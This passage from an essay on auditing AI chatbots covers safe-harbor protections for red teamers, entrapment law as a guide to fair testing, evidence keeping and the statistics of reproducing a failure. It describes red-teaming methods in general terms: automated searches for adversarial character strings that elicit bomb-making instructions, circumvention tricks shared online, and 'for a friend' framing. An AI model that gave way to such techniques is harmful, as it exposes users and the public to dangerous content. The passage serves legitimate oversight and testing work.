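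For most auditors, the more likely penalty is that the provider closes their accounts. This costs the provider nothing and can end a study halfway through. It also biases the remaining data, because the provider is most likely to close the accounts used to ask the riskiest questions.

### Protecting good-faith research

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked providers for two commitments. The first is a promise not to sue researchers who test systems in good faith and follow agreed rules for disclosing what they find. The second is to protect those researchers' accounts from suspension. (Red teaming means attacking a system deliberately to find its weaknesses.)

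If researchers have to register before the second promise protects them, the company learns which accounts are theirs and can treat them differently. Longpre and colleagues suggest that independent organisations could select the researchers, or that companies could offer a fair appeal after a suspension. An independent organisation could also keep the account names sealed until the study was over, and step in only if the company closed one of the accounts.

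Existing protections mostly cover computer security research. In 2022 the US Department of Justice told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, and said that creating false accounts on housing or job sites was not enough for a charge. The policy does not stop companies from suing. In 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend an exemption from copyright law for research on the trustworthiness of AI. It found that researchers' difficulties came mainly from platforms' control over accounts, which an exemption would not change.

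Some tests are illegal for nearly everyone, however good the motive. An auditor who checks whether a system will make child sexual abuse material may commit a serious crime if the system produces any, so auditors without legal permission should not run such tests. Under the preamble to the EU's 2026 amendments, red teaming to check compliance with the new ban is acceptable where national law allows it. The British government proposed in November 2025 that authorised organisations should be able to run these tests.

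### Entrapment in English and American law

A provider may object that the tester provoked the failure. Criminal courts have long dealt with a similar complaint, entrapment, in which agents of the state cause someone to commit a crime and then prosecute that person. In English law, a judge can respond to entrapment by halting the prosecution as an abuse of the court's process or by excluding evidence that would make the trial unfair, but entrapment is not a defence.

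The House of Lords set out the test in *R v Looseley* (2001), which decided two drug cases. In one, an undercover officer rang a suspected dealer and asked for heroin, and the man readily agreed. The Lords upheld his conviction. In the other, officers offered a man cheap cigarettes and kept pressing him for heroin until he got them some, although he had said he was not interested in it. The Lords held that the trial judge had been entitled to halt that case.

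The main question in *Looseley* is whether the officers gave the defendant only an unexceptional opportunity to break the law, as another customer might have. Judges also consider the officers' reasons, how well they were supervised and how hard they pushed. In an earlier case, *Nottingham City Council v Amin* (2000), two plain-clothes officers flagged down a taxi in an area where its driver had no licence to pick people up. He took them where they asked and they paid the fare. The court accepted the evidence because the officers behaved like ordinary passengers.

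American federal law focuses more on the defendant. If there is evidence that the government induced the crime, prosecutors must prove that the defendant was already disposed to commit it. In *Jacobson v. United States* (1992), government agents sent a Nebraska farmer letters from invented organisations for 26 months before he ordered illegal pornography. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because prosecutors had not proved that he was disposed to buy it before the letters began. California's courts ask instead whether the police conduct would probably have led a normally law-abiding person to offend, which is closer to the English approach.

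These rules concern agents of the state and criminal trials. A campaigner's test is not legally entrapment, and most action against an AI provider would be civil or administrative. Many penalties also require no proof of intent, so the provider's disposition may not matter. The cases are still a useful guide to what makes a test fair.

### Ordinary prompts and built ones

An officer might ask a chatbot, "My daughter is three and weighs 14 kilos. How much paracetamol can I give her?" and be told a dangerous dose. Parents ask such questions every day, so this is an unexceptional opportunity under *Looseley*, and the provider could hardly argue that the officer had created the failure. The model is not on trial, so the American test of predisposition would concern whether the company's product already tended to give such answers, which other users' conversations could settle.

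Suppose an auditor runs a program that tries 50,000 variations of a request until a string of apparently random characters makes the system explain how to build a bomb. No ordinary customer would do this. The result proves that the weakness exists, but a court applying the reasoning in *Looseley* to a claim about ordinary service might well give this evidence little weight.

The built prompt is much better evidence when the law requires a provider to resist attacks. The EU's new ban on systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent covers systems designed for that purpose. It also covers systems that lack adequate safeguards if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification. The safeguards must take foreseeable misuse into account. Under the preamble to the European Parliament and Council regulation, this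 includes foreseeable ways of getting round the safeguards. A trick that thousands of people share online is foreseeable. An officer who tries it is doing what a dishonest user would do, so it doesn't matter that honest users would not.

Many tests fall between these examples. The researchers who posed as teenagers said the information was "for a friend", as a real teenager might easily do. Persistence is harder to judge. Two hours of pressure looks excessive in a test purchase, but some distressed people talk to chatbots for hours. An auditor can defend a long conversation by showing that users have similar ones, and should report how many attempts it took to get the harmful answer.

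### From receipt to transcript

Inspectors must be able to prove later what happened at the checkout. NIST tells inspectors who find a wrong price with a hand-held scanner to scan the item again at a checkout and ask for a printed receipt, which records what a customer would have paid. They should discuss their findings only with an authorised representative of the store, and release them only as public-records law permits.

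The other side also needs a chance to check the result. When British officials test electrical equipment they have bought, and the results lead to a prosecution or an enforcement notice, *Test purchases, powers of entry etc and warrants* provides for requests from the seller and others with an interest in the case. British product-safety law generally lets such people arrange their own test of the goods, if practicable. In England, an officer who takes a formal food sample normally divides it into three parts: one for the official analyst, one for the owner, and one to be kept in case the first two results conflict.

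An AI auditor can keep similar evidence:

| In a shop or laboratory | For an AI system |
|---|---|
| Receipt | Full transcript and screen recording, with the time of each message |
| Production code | Model name, app version, subscription, country, settings and age of the account |
| Sealed sample | Unedited files, with a cryptographic digest lodged with an outsider on the day of the test |
| Second sample for the defence | The exact prompts and settings, and the provider's own logs |
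| Repeat analysis | Further runs of the same prompt, with every result reported |

A transcript is easier to fake than a faulty charger, because anyone can edit the text on a web page before taking a picture of it. The digest proves that nobody has changed the file since the auditor lodged it, but not that the chatbot wrote the words. The provider's logs can prove that, so a provider that disputes a transcript has better evidence to check than most shopkeepers do after a test purchase. To find the conversation, the provider needs to know which account the auditor used. The auditor should therefore hand over the account names, but only when the tests are finished, and use new accounts for any follow-up.

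Logs are kept for a limited time, so a private auditor who expects a dispute should promptly ask the provider to preserve them. The AI Office can order the provider to do so. Preserving logs conflicts with the Commission's power to switch off logging during an evaluation, which leaves the provider without an independent record of the answers. The Commission's transcripts are then the only copy, so it will need to keep them complete and let the provider's experts examine them.

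### The right of reply

European officials generally have to hear a company before they act against it. Under the 2019 regulation on EUR-Lex, they must state the exact grounds for a measure and normally give the company at least 10 working days to respond. In an emergency, they can act first and hear the company afterwards. Under the European Commission rules, before the Commission fines the provider of a general-purpose model, it must send the provider its preliminary findings, allow at least 21 days for a written reply and give access to the file on request.

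Private auditors have no such statutory duty, but a reply from the audited company can reveal mistakes. In the dispute over ChatGPT's missing alerts to parents, a record of when the testers linked each account and sent each worrying message would let an outsider check OpenAI's explanation.

The best time to ask the provider for a reply is between collecting the evidence and publishing it, because a change to the service can no longer spoil the audit by then. The auditor should also keep some unused questions for a later test, in case the provider fixes only the answers in the transcripts.

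### When nobody can reproduce the answer

A chatbot's answer may be impossible to reproduce, unlike a charger's failure in a laboratory. Even an archived copy of the model might not reproduce it without the instructions, filters, stored notes and search results that the service used at the time.

Courts accept some evidence that nobody can test twice. In *California v. Trombetta* (1984), motorists accused of drink-driving argued that the police should have kept samples of their breath. The Supreme Court held that the Constitution did not require this, partly because the motorists had other ways to challenge the result, such as examining the machine and its calibration records. By the same reasoning, a transcript may still be useful evidence even if the answer cannot be repeated. But the provider should get the original files and enough detail to run the test again, so that it has a fair chance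 to challenge the transcript.

A failed attempt to repeat an auditor's result often proves little. Suppose an auditor sends a prompt 200 times and gets four dangerous answers, a rate of 2 per cent. The provider then tries it 50 times and gets none. If the true rate is still 2 per cent, this will happen 36 per cent of the time (0.98^50). The provider would need 149 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one dangerous answer.

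If the provider ran the prompt 1,000 times without a failure, chance would be an unlikely explanation for the disagreement. If the failure rate were the same in both sets of runs, all four failures would fall among the auditor's 200 less than once in 1,000 times. The provider may have repaired the fault or used different settings, or the auditor's transcripts may be false. Unlike a new test, logs from the original date would help show which explanation is right.

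The EU's ban on sexual images requires the outcome to be "reproducible", so the number of test runs matters legally, but the law sets no minimum rate. If a prompt produces a prohibited image in three of 20 independent attempts, the estimated rate is 15 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 3 to 38 per cent. Even at 3 per cent, a user who kept trying would probably succeed within a few dozen attempts. One image from one attempt would prove only that the system made it once, and the provider could still argue that the outcome had not been shown to be reproducible.
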